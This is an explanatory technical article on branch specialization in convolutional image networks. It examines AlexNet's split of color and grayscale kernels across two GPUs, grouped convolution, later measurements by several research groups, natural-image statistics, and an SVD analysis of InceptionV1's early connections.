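# Branch specialization in convolutional vision networks

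## What a branch is, and what it means for one to specialize

Some image-recognition networks have layers that are split into branches, which are parts that cannot exchange information for a stretch of the network. Branch specialization is the tendency of related features to gather in the same branch. The earliest reported case is in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which describes AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers spread it over two and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. After training, one half held mostly color-agnostic kernels and the other mostly color-specific ones, although nothing in the design required that division.

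### Kernels, channels and layers

A convolutional vision network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another using kernels, which are small blocks of weights as deep as the input stack. In AlexNet's first layer, a kernel measures 11×11×3, or 11 pixels high, 11 pixels wide and three colors deep. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the 363 products and a constant called the bias. It then shifts the kernel by four pixels and repeats the calculation. The sums form a new grid. AlexNet replaces every negative value in this grid with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and the result is a channel.

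Each kernel produces one channel, so AlexNet's first layer, which has 96 kernels, produces 96 channels. The second layer takes these as input, much as the first takes the three color channels of the image. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on labeled images.

The documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolutional layer in a widely used software library, gives the output as a sum over input channels:

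output_j = bias_j + Σ_k weight_jk ⋆ input_k

Here ⋆ stands for the sliding multiplication just described, j indexes the kernels, and k indexes the incoming channels. We can picture the weights as a table with a row for each kernel and a column for each incoming channel. Each cell holds a small grid of weights, 5×5 in AlexNet's second layer, and which cells exist determines how the layer is divided into branches.

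Strictly speaking, a neuron is the value of a channel at a single position in the image, but articles in the online journal Distill often use "neuron" for the whole channel.

### How researchers tell what a channel responds to

In the first layer, viewing a kernel's weights is enough to tell what it responds to. Each kernel has three color channels, so its weights can be shown as a small color image, and Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of theirs this way. A kernel with gray stripes, called a Gabor filter, responds to edges of one orientation and spacing, whatever their color. A kernel with a blob that changes from one hue to another responds to a color difference.

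This stops working one layer up, where a kernel is 48 or 96 channels deep and can't be shown as a single color image. Researchers then use feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes a procedure that starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the channel's activity, adjusts the pixels slightly to increase that activity, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the channel but look like nothing in a photograph. To avoid this, researchers usually penalize fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns robust to such changes build up.

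The older alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out those that excite the channel most. The photographs are varied, but they mix what excites the channel with whatever happens to appear alongside it. An optimized image usually shows one extreme example and misses the rest of the channel's range, so the two methods work best as checks on each other. For example, one channel of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) responded to fur texture, but its optimized image resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images and forced them to differ, some had no eyes, and the photographs that excited the channel included one of a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur.

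Some channels don't fit any single description, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A feature, meaning a property of the image that something in the network responds to, may therefore correspond to a direction (a weighted combination of several channels) rather than to one channel. Any count of "the color channels in this branch" assumes that each channel stands for one feature, which is doubtful given channels like this one.

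### Grouped convolution

The 256 kernels in AlexNet's second layer measure 5×5×48, although the first layer supplies 96 channels. Each kernel reads only the 48 channels that sit on its own GPU. That makes 256 × 5 × 5 × 48 = 307,200 weights, where kernels reading all 96 channels would need 614,400. Laid out as a table of kernels against incoming channels, the layer looks like this:

| | 48 channels on GPU 1 | 48 channels on GPU 2 |
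|---|---|---|
| 128 kernels on GPU 1 | 153,600 weights | none |
| 128 kernels on GPU 2 | none | 153,600 weights |

Mathematicians call this kind of table block diagonal. Its empty blocks are connections the network was built without, rather than weights that training pushed to zero, so training cannot create them.

This arrangement is called grouped convolution. According to the PyTorch documentation, a convolution with two groups is equivalent to two layers side by side, each reading half the input channels and producing half the output channels. In general, using g groups reduces a kernel's depth from c channels to c/g, while the number of channels entering and leaving the layer stays the same (Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues, 2016, *Deep Roots*). The layer therefore has 1/g as many weights.

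Grouping can remove many connections without reducing accuracy. Ioannou and colleagues trained a network with eight groups in one layer and four in a later one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 92.15 percent accuracy with about a third of the original network's weights, compared with 92.11 percent for the original. Their explanation is that a kernel is unlikely to need the output of every kernel in the previous layer. The result fits that explanation, but the networks were trained with the groups in place from the start, so their features could develop around the missing connections.

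According to *Structured Sparsification with Joint Optimization of Group Convolution and Channel Shuffle* (2020), an ordinary layer can be converted into a grouped one after training, without changing what it computes, only if its incoming and outgoing channels can be reordered to make the table of weights block diagonal. Ordinary training from random weights does not produce such a layer unless something in the procedure favors sparse connections.

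### From groups to branches

A branch is a sequence of layers that takes no input from the layers parallel to it, although later layers take input from both. In AlexNet, the first two layers are split into a pair of branches, one on each GPU. The third layer takes input from both branches, and the fourth and fifth layers are split again across the same two GPUs.

In the first layer, both halves receive the same image in all three colors. They differ in where their output goes, since the channels of each half feed only the second-layer kernels on the same GPU. Whatever sorts the first-layer kernels into two kinds must therefore act backward from the second layer, through the corrections that training passes down. A kernel gets different corrections depending on which later kernels use its output.

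*Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns* (2016) lists several ways to combine branches when they meet again: concatenation (stacking the channels side by side), summation or averaging, and maxout, which keeps only the largest of the corresponding values. AlexNet and InceptionV1 concatenate their branches, while many later networks add them. Concatenating and adding are equivalent when a convolution follows the concatenation.

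Call the outputs of two branches B₁ and B₂, and suppose the next layer reads both. Its table of weights splits by columns into a part A₁ that reads the first branch and a part A₂ that reads the second. Each kernel adds up its products over all incoming channels, and it makes no difference to the total whether one first takes a subtotal for each branch:

[A₁ A₂] applied to the stack of B₁ and B₂ = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

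Concatenating and then convolving is thus the same as giving each branch its own last convolution and adding the results. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, used this identity for ResNeXt, a network whose blocks each contain many branches of identical shape (32 in the paper's main example). They wrote the same block as a sum of branches, as a concatenation and as a grouped convolution, trained all three, and got the same results. The identity holds only if the ReLU comes after the addition, and it does not apply to maxout at all. If one branch contributes 3 and the other −2, a ReLU applied to the total gives 1, but separate ReLUs followed by addition give 3.

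Xie and colleagues warn that branches can be too shallow to be separate. If each branch has just two layers, where the first reads the full input and the second adds its output to a common sum, then the first layers together form one wide, ordinary layer and the second layers form another, with no block of weights missing from either. Separation needs at least one layer in the middle that reads only its own branch. AlexNet's first three layers just meet this requirement, since the first reads the whole image, the second reads its own half and the third reads everything.

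### Why position means nothing in an ordinary layer

Suppose someone takes an ordinary layer and swaps kernel 7 with kernel 60. If the next layer's columns 7 and 60 change places too, every sum in that layer has the same terms in a different order, and the network's output is exactly what it was. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write a network with one hidden layer as

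f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j)

where w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, σ is a nonlinear step such as ReLU, and a_j holds its outgoing weights. The index j does no work except to keep each unit's weights together. The same holds for convolutional layers as long as whole kernels move; as *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out, shuffling the positions inside a kernel does change what the network computes.

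Training preserves this symmetry too. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this in two steps. First, reordering the starting weights before training gives the same trained network in the new order. Second, all the starting weights in a layer come from the same random distribution, so every reordering of them is as likely as the original. Training is therefore equally likely to end in any ordering of the same kernels, and a color detector is as likely to be channel 1 as channel 96.

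The order of channels does matter slightly in AlexNet, because the network scales each channel's activity by that of its neighbors, five channels at a time. Krizhevsky and colleagues still call the ordering "of course arbitrary", because they fixed it before training and it has no meaning.

Groups break the symmetry. If a first-layer kernel moves to the other GPU, a different set of second-layer kernels reads its output. Rearranging the next layer can't compensate, because the weights it would need lie in the empty blocks, so reorderings have to stay inside a group. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration* gives the number of these reorderings as ((C/γ)!)^γ for C channels in γ groups, compared with C! in an ordinary layer. For AlexNet's 96 first-layer channels, the number drops from 96! to (48!)², a factor of about 6.4 × 10²⁷, which is the number of ways to choose which 48 kernels go on GPU 1. All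 those choices would give equivalent networks in an ordinary layer, but in AlexNet they give different ones, except that the two halves can be swapped entirely if each kernel moves together with the kernels that read it.

### Specialization, measured against chance

*Branch Specialization* (2021), by Chelsea Voss and colleagues, contrasts a branched layer with a normal one, in which a given feature is equally likely to appear in any channel. A branch is specialized when features of one kind appear in it more often than they would if placed at random.

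The comparison takes a little combinatorics. Say a layer has N channels, a branch holds n of them, and k channels respond to features of the same kind. Random placement puts all k in that branch with probability

n/N × (n−1)/(N−1) × … × (n−k+1)/(N−k+1)

In a layer of 96 channels split into equal halves, five related channels would all land in the same half by chance about 6 percent of the time, so finding them together is weak evidence of specialization. For ten related channels, the chance is roughly 1 in 860. The same coincidence is much rarer in a smaller branch, so even a few features grouped there can yield a strikingly low probability.

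Such a probability is only as reliable as the categories used to calculate it. People decide mostly by eye which channels count as "color" or "curve" channels, and someone who looks at a branch before naming the categories will always find one that fits. The test is fair if the categories were chosen without regard to the branches. Even then, a tiny probability doesn't show what caused the grouping. Random placement is the baseline because it describes what would happen if the separation between branches made no difference, but no theorem guarantees random placement in a branched layer.

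Once the features do depart from that baseline, three things need explaining.

- Where do the features come from? AlexNet's color kernels might owe their existence to the split, or a network without branches might form the same kernels and scatter them through the layer.
- Why do related features end up together? Training rewards correct classification and contains no term for tidiness, so the explanation has to lie in how kernels in successive layers depend on one another.
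- What decides which branch gets them? AlexNet's halves are interchangeable, and only chance, through the random starting weights, can settle which GPU ends up with color. In InceptionV1, where color and curve detectors gather in the small branches with 5×5 kernels, the branches differ in size and in kernel width, and either difference could tip the outcome.

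## AlexNet's two halves: color-agnostic and color-specific kernels

Krizhevsky and colleagues had to split AlexNet across two GPUs because one did not have enough memory, but they did not have to cut connections between the halves. The GPUs could read and write each other's memory directly, so in principle every kernel could have taken input from every channel. That communication would have slowed training, so the researchers limited it to certain layers, which let them tune it to an acceptable share of the computation. Training still took five to six days for about 90 passes through the images.

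### The connections, layer by layer

AlexNet has five convolutional layers. For each layer, the table lists the kernels on each GPU, their inputs, and the layer's total number of weights, excluding biases.

| Layer | Kernels per GPU | Kernel size | Input | Weights in layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 11×11×3 | the image | 34,848 |
| 2 | 128 | 5×5×48 | layer 1, same GPU | 307,200 |
| 3 | 192 | 3×3×256 | layer 2, both GPUs | 884,736 |
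| 4 | 192 | 3×3×192 | layer 3, same GPU | 663,552 |
| 5 | 128 | 3×3×192 | layer 4, same GPU | 442,368 |

Three fully connected layers follow. Each of their neurons takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, on both cards. The last layer produces the scores for the 1,000 classes.

Layer 3 starts AlexNet's second split as layer 1 starts the first, since the kernels in both layers receive every input channel but send their output only to the next layer on their own GPU. AlexNet therefore has two split stretches, layers 1 to 2 and layers 3 to 5, the second being longer. The architecture doesn't link either half of the first stretch to the half of the second on the same GPU, because a layer-3 kernel on GPU 1 receives GPU 2's channels in the same way as those from its own GPU.

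### What Krizhevsky and colleagues reported

Krizhevsky and colleagues briefly describe the division in section 6.1 of the paper, beside a figure showing the 48 first-layer kernels from GPU 1 above the 48 from GPU 2. They call the kernels on GPU 1 "largely color-agnostic" and those on GPU 2 "largely color-specific", and they attribute the difference to the restricted connections. They report that the division occurs in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two kinds of kernels may switch GPUs.

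Their only evidence is the figure, which shows one trained network, so readers have to take their word that the division appears in "every run". They don't define the two kinds of kernel, count them, state how many runs they inspected or test whether the division could be due to chance. They probably saw a fair number of runs, because their competition entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, describes Krizhevsky adjusting the network's settings and retraining it over a year.

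The causal claim has even less behind it. To show that the missing connections sorted the kernels, one would compare the split network with an unsplit one. Krizhevsky and colleagues did train an unsplit network on a single GPU, but they printed none of its kernels. (Color and brightness kernels also form in networks without branches, which narrows what the split can be responsible for.)

Kernels can be counted by half only in versions of AlexNet that keep the two halves separate. The version in PyTorch's library of vision models follows a later design, from *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, according to PyTorch's *AlexNet* page. Other researchers have dropped the division because newer graphics cards no longer require it. For example, *Parallel Mechanism of Spectral Feature-Enhanced Maps in EEG-Based Cognitive Workload Classification* uses an undivided AlexNet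 with 64 kernels in the first layer and 192 in the second.

The original code became public only in March 2025, when the Computer History Museum and Google released it. Until then, as eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source* notes, the repositories called AlexNet were recreations based on the paper. With the original code, researchers can repeat the training from many random starts and count the kernels each time. Recounting the 96 kernels in the published figure would also require the trained weights, but Hsu announced a release of source code.

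### How complete the separation is

The first measurements came from Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner, who study color vision. In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), they found that AlexNet separates chromatic from achromatic information in its early layers. Flachot gives the numbers in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The two researchers used 35 copies of the network, one already trained and 34 that they trained themselves with enough randomness to make the copies differ.

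To sort the first-layer kernels on a scale from color to brightness, they built a color space from the directions in which the pixels of the training images vary most, and calculated which direction each kernel prefers. A kernel whose preferred direction has an elevation of 0° responds only to color, and one at 90° responds only to brightness. They called kernels below 45° color kernels and the rest luminance kernels. The choice of cutoff has limited effect because the kernels cluster into two groups of about equal size.

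In 32 of the 35 networks, color kernels gathered in one half more than chance would explain, and in many of these the separation was nearly perfect. Exceeding chance is a much weaker result than near-perfect separation. In a network with 48 color kernels and 48 luminance kernels, random placement would put about 24 color kernels in each half, give or take two or three. It would produce a split as uneven as 31 to 17 in fewer than one in a hundred networks. A network can therefore pass a test against chance with about a third of its color kernels in the half with fewer of them. Flachot's result confirms a strong tendency to separate, but the degree varies from network to network.

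Counts like these depend heavily on the test. In an earlier study that Flachot discusses, Engilberge and colleagues found that fewer than 15 percent of units were sensitive to color in every layer of AlexNet and of VGG-19, a deeper network. Flachot suggests that the figure was low because the test images came from classes such as planes and sheep, for which color is a poor guide, and because the study tested color preferences with single-hue images. A kernel that responds to the border between two colors would barely react to such an image.

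Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, used a different layout and a different measure. The two branches in these networks stay apart through all five convolutional layers and meet only at the fully connected ones. Tamura trained 16 of them from random weights, with some variation in the learning rate and in the batch size (the number of images behind each adjustment of the weights). For every first-layer kernel, Tamura compared the pattern of weights in the red, green and blue channels, took the lowest of the three pairwise correlations, r, and calculated

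color index = 0.5 − 0.5 r

A gray kernel has the same pattern in all three channels, so r is 1 and the index is 0. If two channels have exactly opposite patterns, the index is 1.

The index differed significantly between the branches in 12 of the 16 networks. In one of them, the median was 0.46 in one branch and 0.005 in the other, a division about as clean as in the original figure. In one of the four networks without a significant difference, the medians were 0.0068 and 0.019. Separation tended to be stronger with smaller batches, but it still varied widely among networks with the same batch size.

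Taken literally, "every run" is too strong. These two studies found exceptions in 3 of 35 runs and 4 of 16, though the 4 came from a layout that Krizhevsky and colleagues never used. This doesn't show that they misreported their own runs, but a reader who saw only their figure would expect the division to be more reliable than it is.

Tamura's measurements also show that the two halves often differ in more than color. In all 16 networks, kernels with a high color index tended to respond to coarse patterns and have a weak preference for any orientation, while gray kernels tended to be finely striped and to prefer one orientation. The halves differed significantly in orientation preference in 10 networks, in preferred spatial frequency (how fine the pattern is) in 10, and in color, orientation and frequency together in 8. The half with mostly color kernels therefore usually has mostly coarse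 blobs too. Color was the most frequent difference by a small margin, but because these properties vary together, the sorting could act on any of them.

### Other networks with split early layers

Voss and colleagues report in *Branch Specialization* that the division appears consistently when they retrain AlexNet, and that it also appears in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet, whose images are labeled by object, but Voss and colleagues got the same division with Places, another collection of natural images. They give no counts, so these results don't show how often the division fails to appear.

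Tamura also gave two parallel branches to VGG11 and ResNet26, which are built quite differently from AlexNet, and trained one network of each design. In ResNet26, the median color index was 0.43 in one branch and 0.027 in the other. In VGG11, the medians were 0.022 and 0.00082. This difference was significant, but both branches consist mostly of gray kernels. Because the VGG11 kernels are only 3×3, Tamura judged their orientation and frequency by eye.

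In two networks with more than two branches, the branches differed in spatial frequency as well as color. A version of AlexNet with three branches developed one for color, with a median index of 0.66, and two nearly gray ones, one of which preferred finer stripes than the other. Voss and colleagues built a small network with four branches in its first layer. They describe the branches as high-frequency and black-and-white, mid-frequency and mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency and colored, and low-frequency and colored. Both results suggest that branches divide first by color and then by frequency, although each result comes from a single network.

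All of these comparisons depend on categories that people chose after seeing the kernels. Ioannou and colleagues have evidence that needs no such categories. In their small networks for CIFAR-10, they measured how strongly each channel's activity correlated with that of each channel in the next layer, which was divided into groups. The correlation matrix had one block along its diagonal for each group, and the blocks became clearer as the number of groups rose.

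Part of this block pattern is trivial, because a kernel's output has to depend on the channels it reads. But all the channels respond to the same photographs, so a kernel could easily correlate with channels it never reads. The low correlations outside the blocks suggest that channels with related activity had ended up in the same group. They don't show whether that activity was related to color.

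### The later layers

Voss and colleagues used feature visualization to examine AlexNet's later layers. In the second layer, the channels of the two branches still look different in the same way as in the first. Beyond that, the single overall split seems to give way to dozens of small clusters of channels, each assigned to one of the branches, though Voss and colleagues write that it's hard to rule out seeing patterns in noise.

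This is a little surprising, because the second separated stretch is longer than the first. One likely reason is that layer 3 mixes the halves again, so whatever sorted the early kernels doesn't directly affect the later ones. Tamura's networks, which have no such mixing layer, fit this explanation. For each channel in layers 2 to 5, Tamura generated the image that excites it most and calculated a color index for the image. The index differed significantly between branches in 15 of the 16 networks at layers 2 and 3, and in all 16 at layers 4 and 5.

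Much of the color separation in later layers seems to originate in the first. The larger the color difference between two branches in layer 1, the larger it tended to be in later layers, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.80. But the network whose first-layer medians were 0.0068 and 0.019 also developed one branch with more colorful images than the other from layer 2 onward, so later layers can separate without a clear division in the first.

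The two branches' representations also become less similar in deeper layers. Tamura showed each network 1,000 images, calculated how differently a branch responded to each pair of images, and correlated the resulting table for one branch with the table for the other. In layer 1 the correlation was high in every network, with a median of 0.82, and was almost unrelated to how much the branches differed in color. So a branch of gray stripes and a branch of colored blobs distinguish much the same images. By layer 5 the median had fallen to 0.33.

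To test what each branch contributes to recognition, Tamura silenced one by setting its final output to zero. In one network, this lowered the share of images whose correct label was among the top five guesses from 52 percent to 22 or 29 percent, depending on the branch. Tamura then ranked the 1,000 classes by how much accuracy each had lost. For 27 of the 32 branches, silencing hurt the 398 classes of animate things significantly more than the rest, and this difference tended to be larger for branches with more colorful first-layer kernels (a correlation of 0.59). The color branch therefore appears to matter most for recognizing animals, at least with these classes. Tamura expects the branches to have different functions with a collection of scenes or faces.

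AlexNet as a whole still responds to color after the early layers. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* reports a lower average response to color in the higher layers, while Flachot, summarizing the same work, stresses a marked rise in the last convolutional layer. The two accounts are compatible. Absolute responses were weak because the test images, colored disks on a gray background, hardly excite channels that respond to complex shapes, but responses to colored disks grew relative to responses to gray ones.

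Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, avoided the problem by tailoring the test to each channel. They took the piece of a training photograph that activated the channel most, divided it into segments by color, and changed the color of one segment at a time. Color sensitivity peaked in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of both deeper networks they tested, VGG-16 and VGG-19. These results are averages over whole layers, so they are compatible with the absence of a color half that Voss and colleagues describe.

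### Does the split make the network more accurate?

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet, which was trained on two GPUs, with a one-GPU network that had half as many kernels in most convolutional layers. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images for which the first guess is wrong, was 1.7 percentage points lower. Its top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among the first five guesses, was 1.2 points lower.

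The one-GPU network has no split, but it also has fewer kernels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The gain could come entirely from AlexNet's extra kernels. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, AlexNet has 2,332,704 convolutional weights and the one-GPU network has exactly half as many.

Even as a test of size, the comparison favors the smaller network, as Krizhevsky and colleagues note. Most of the network's parameters are in the first fully connected layer, which takes the last convolutional layer's output as input. To keep the two networks' parameter counts close, the researchers left the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers at full size, so the smaller network is more than half as big as AlexNet.

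Ioannou and colleagues tested the groups fairly, by keeping the kernels and restoring the missing connections. The version with groups had about 1 percent lower top-5 error. They reported that the groups remove roughly 57 percent of the connection weights, but the layer sizes imply a smaller reduction. With every connection in place, the convolutional layers would have 3,745,824 weights. The groups remove 38 percent of those, which is only about 2 percent of the parameters in the whole network.

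Ioannou and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer connections can do better because a well-chosen sparse structure can reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet overfit substantially whenever they left out either of their main remedies, which were training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and switching off random neurons during training.

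Groups improved accuracy less in later networks. Ioannou and colleagues added them to ResNet-50, using many groups in the early layers and fewer in the later ones. The best version reached 91.8 percent top-5 accuracy with 27 percent fewer parameters, compared with 91.6 percent for the original. A version with 40 percent fewer parameters reached 91.5 percent. In ResNet-200, groups removed 44 percent of the parameters and raised the top-5 error from 6.23 to 6.30 percent. Groups barely changed accuracy in these networks, so AlexNet's gain of a full point looks like the exception.

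None of these experiments isolates the effect of specialization on accuracy, since a grouped network could be more accurate whether or not its color kernels gather in one group. Isolating it requires comparing split networks that differ in how well they separated color-specific from color-agnostic kernels. Among Flachot's 35 copies, those with a cleaner division tended to be somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. But accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across all the copies, so even going from poor to near-perfect separation can't have improved it much.

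Tamura found practically no relation (0.026) across 16 networks between accuracy and how strongly a network separated color from brightness. Tamura also varied the batch size and learning rate, which weakens the test because both affect accuracy on their own and could hide a small benefit. The networks' top-5 accuracy was between 48 and 53 percent, far below the original AlexNet's roughly 82 percent. If separating color from brightness helps recognition at all, the effect is too small to explain why training produces this separation so regularly.

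## The color division in networks without branches

Color kernels and brightness kernels form whether or not a network is split. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalog of that network's early channels, treats it as well known that the first layer of a convolutional network reliably contains Gabor filters and color-contrast detectors, and InceptionV1's first layers have no branches. A split could still cause the two kinds of kernel to separate.

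In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network already contains two loosely connected groups of kernels in its first two layers, one for color and one for black and white, and that these groups settle into the branches when a network has them. If they are right, something other than the split into branches must produce two distinct kinds of kernel, and each kind must connect mainly to its own set of kernels in the next layer. Vision researchers had studied the first condition years before AlexNet, using photographs rather than a network.

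### Color and brightness in natural images

In most photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel rise and fall together, since a shadow darkens all three. Suppose each value has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance is then 1 + 2ρ along the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, which measures brightness, and 1 − ρ along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which measures the difference between red and green. If ρ is 0.95, these variances are 2.9 and 0.05, so the variance in brightness is 58 times as large.

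Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for such directions. It first finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski (2001), in *Chromatic structure of natural scenes*, applied it to pixels from photographs of vegetation and rocks, which they had converted to the responses of the eye's three types of cone, L, M and S (for long, middle and short wavelengths). To within a few hundredths, the directions were

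(L + M + S)/√3, (L + M − 2S)/√6 and (L − M)/√2

The first PCA direction is brightness, the second contrasts yellow with blue, and the third contrasts red with green. This is weaker evidence for a natural division than it looks, because PCA will find color contrasts in any data where the three signals rise and fall together. In such data, the first direction has only positive entries, so any direction at right angles to it must have both positive and negative ones.

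Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't have this constraint. It describes each small patch of an image, x, as a sum of fixed patterns,

x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

and chooses the patterns a₁ to aₙ so that the amounts s₁ to sₙ are as independent of each other as possible. With natural images, this leads to patterns that are mostly absent from any given patch and strongly present in a few. The directions need not be at right angles, and the method uses no labels.

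In *Independent component analysis applied to feature extraction from colour and stereo images*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2000) learned patterns from 50,000 patches of 12×12 pixels, taken from 20 photographs of forests, wildlife and rocks. The patterns fell into clear bright/dark, blue/yellow and red/green groups, though the bright/dark ones contained a slight amount of blue/yellow. Most were bright/dark and resembled Gabor filters. The color patterns were much coarser, about as coarse as the coarsest bright/dark ones. Hoyer and Hyvärinen remark that the coarse patterns of both kinds could be seen as a system for color and the fine bright/dark ones as a system for form, which is close to how AlexNet's halves divide.

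Some of that coarseness comes from how the data was prepared. Each patch contains 432 numbers (144 pixels in three colors), and the researchers used PCA to reduce these to between 100 and 250 before running ICA. This discards the directions with the least variance, which include fine blue/yellow patterns and all but the coarsest red/green ones. The share of color patterns rose when they kept more directions, but even with 250, more than 60 percent of the patterns were bright/dark. The three groups also appeared in a second set of photographs, with a slightly higher share of color patterns and slightly different opponent colors.

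Wachtler and colleagues made no such reduction. They took patches of 7×7 pixels from eight images and found 147 patterns, as many as there are numbers in a patch. Some were again achromatic edges, and others varied in color, mostly between two opposite hues. The achromatic ones tended to contribute more to the images. The separation was less clean than in the earlier study, because the opponent directions were not at right angles and a few patterns were plain green or purple. The researchers got similar results with several other versions of ICA, so the division doesn't depend on one algorithm.

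Doi, Inui and colleagues, in *Spatiochromatic Receptive Field Properties Derived from Information-Theoretic Analyses of Cone Mosaic Responses*, point out that earlier studies of this kind assumed complete color information at every point of the image, whereas each cone in the retina has only one spectral sensitivity. This difference matters much less for a vision network than for theories of the eye, because the network's input contains all three color values at every pixel.

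A bigger obstacle to comparing these patterns with AlexNet's kernels is that the kernels correspond to ICA's filters, not its patterns. The network multiplies a kernel with the image, just as ICA multiplies a filter w with the image to calculate how much of a pattern is present (s = w · x), and a filter can look different from its pattern. When Wachtler and colleagues calculated the filters, even those for achromatic patterns contained some color variation. They explain that color contributes little to the patterns, so inverting the calculation amplifies it. AlexNet's gray kernels can be almost perfectly gray, so image statistics of this kind don't fully explain why they contain so little color.

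The proportions and shapes differ too. About half of AlexNet's first-layer kernels are color kernels, and most of these are unoriented blobs. In both ICA studies, the color patterns are a minority or contribute less to the images, and most are oriented. Natural images therefore explain why there are two kinds of feature and why color features tend to be coarse, but the details of the kernels must depend partly on the network and its training.

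*Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014), which aimed to make networks run faster, reports that a single spatial pattern multiplied by a single mixture of red, green and blue closely approximates each first-layer kernel in a trained network. The three color planes of a kernel could have held three unrelated patterns. A mixture of (1, 1, 1) gives a gray kernel, and (1, −1, 0) gives a red-green kernel. The kernels thus resemble the opponent patterns from ICA, whose colors lie roughly along one line. The approximation works for both gray and colored kernels, so it doesn't show that they form two separate groups.

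The task also affects which kernels form. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that distinguishes natural photographs from black-and-white ones that software has colorized. Nearly all of its first-layer kernels are sensitive to color, and they have no apparent orientation. This makes sense because the network has to detect odd colors and can largely ignore shapes. The network also differs from an ordinary classifier in having two branches, but if the split only sorted the usual kernels, the gray striped ones would still be present.

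### The connections between the first two layers

None of this shows how the first-layer kernels connect to the second layer. A network could form gray and color kernels and still have every second-layer kernel take input equally from both kinds. To check, Voss and colleagues examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which has branches in most of its later layers but not in these two.

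The analysis began by taking the absolute value of every weight. A red-green kernel and its opposite, a green-red kernel, might connect to the same second-layer kernels with opposite signs. Keeping the signs would make the two look as different as possible, so the analysis measured only how strongly each pair of kernels is connected.

The next step was a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table of numbers M into a sum of simple tables:

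M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The rows of M stand for first-layer kernels and the columns for second-layer kernels. Each left singular vector u has one score for every first-layer kernel, and each right singular vector v has one for every second-layer kernel. The table uvᵀ contains the products of these scores, and the singular value σ scales it. The decomposition puts the largest singular value first, so σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is the best approximation of M that a single pair of vectors can give. First-layer kernels with similar scores tend to connect to the same second-layer kernels.

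For each of two copies of InceptionV1, Voss and colleagues arranged the first-layer kernels by their scores on the first two vectors. One copy was trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a version of the Places collection. The first vector separated color from black and white, and the second appeared to follow spatial frequency. The researchers labeled the axes "color?" and "frequency?" for both copies.

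### What the first singular vector can show

Whether such a result reveals two groups depends on a detail of the calculation. For example, a network could have two gray and two color kernels in the first layer and four kernels, A to D, in the second. Connections within a group have strength 4, and connections between groups have strength 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
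| Gray 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Color 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Color 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

To find the singular values, we can give each column a score, multiply each entry by its column's score and add up each row. Scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give (10, 10, 10, 10), so the uniform vector has a singular value of 10. Scores of (1, 1, −1, −1) give (6, 6, −6, −6), so the vector that separates the groups has a singular value of 6. The other two singular values are zero. The first factor adds 10/4 = 2.5 to every cell, and the second adds 6/4 = 1.5 within the groups and subtracts 1.5 between them, which restores the 4s and 1s.

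The largest factor here reflects only that all the entries are positive and has nothing to do with the groups. If we subtract the mean, 2.5, from every entry, the table contains only 1.5 and −1.5. The uniform vector then has a value of zero, and the separating vector comes first, with its value still 6.

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the first singular vector of any table of positive numbers has entries that all share one sign, so it can't give gray kernels positive scores and color kernels negative ones, however clear the division is. Centering (subtracting the mean) is important here because the table contains absolute values of the weights. Signed weights usually average out near zero and don't cause this problem.

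*Branch Specialization* doesn't state whether the weights were centered, but they probably were. The main text describes an SVD and doesn't mention subtracting the mean. However, the note on contributions credits Chris Olah with "weight PCA experiments", and PCA normally includes centering. The text also calls the first singular vector the largest factor of variation, which fits centered weights better.

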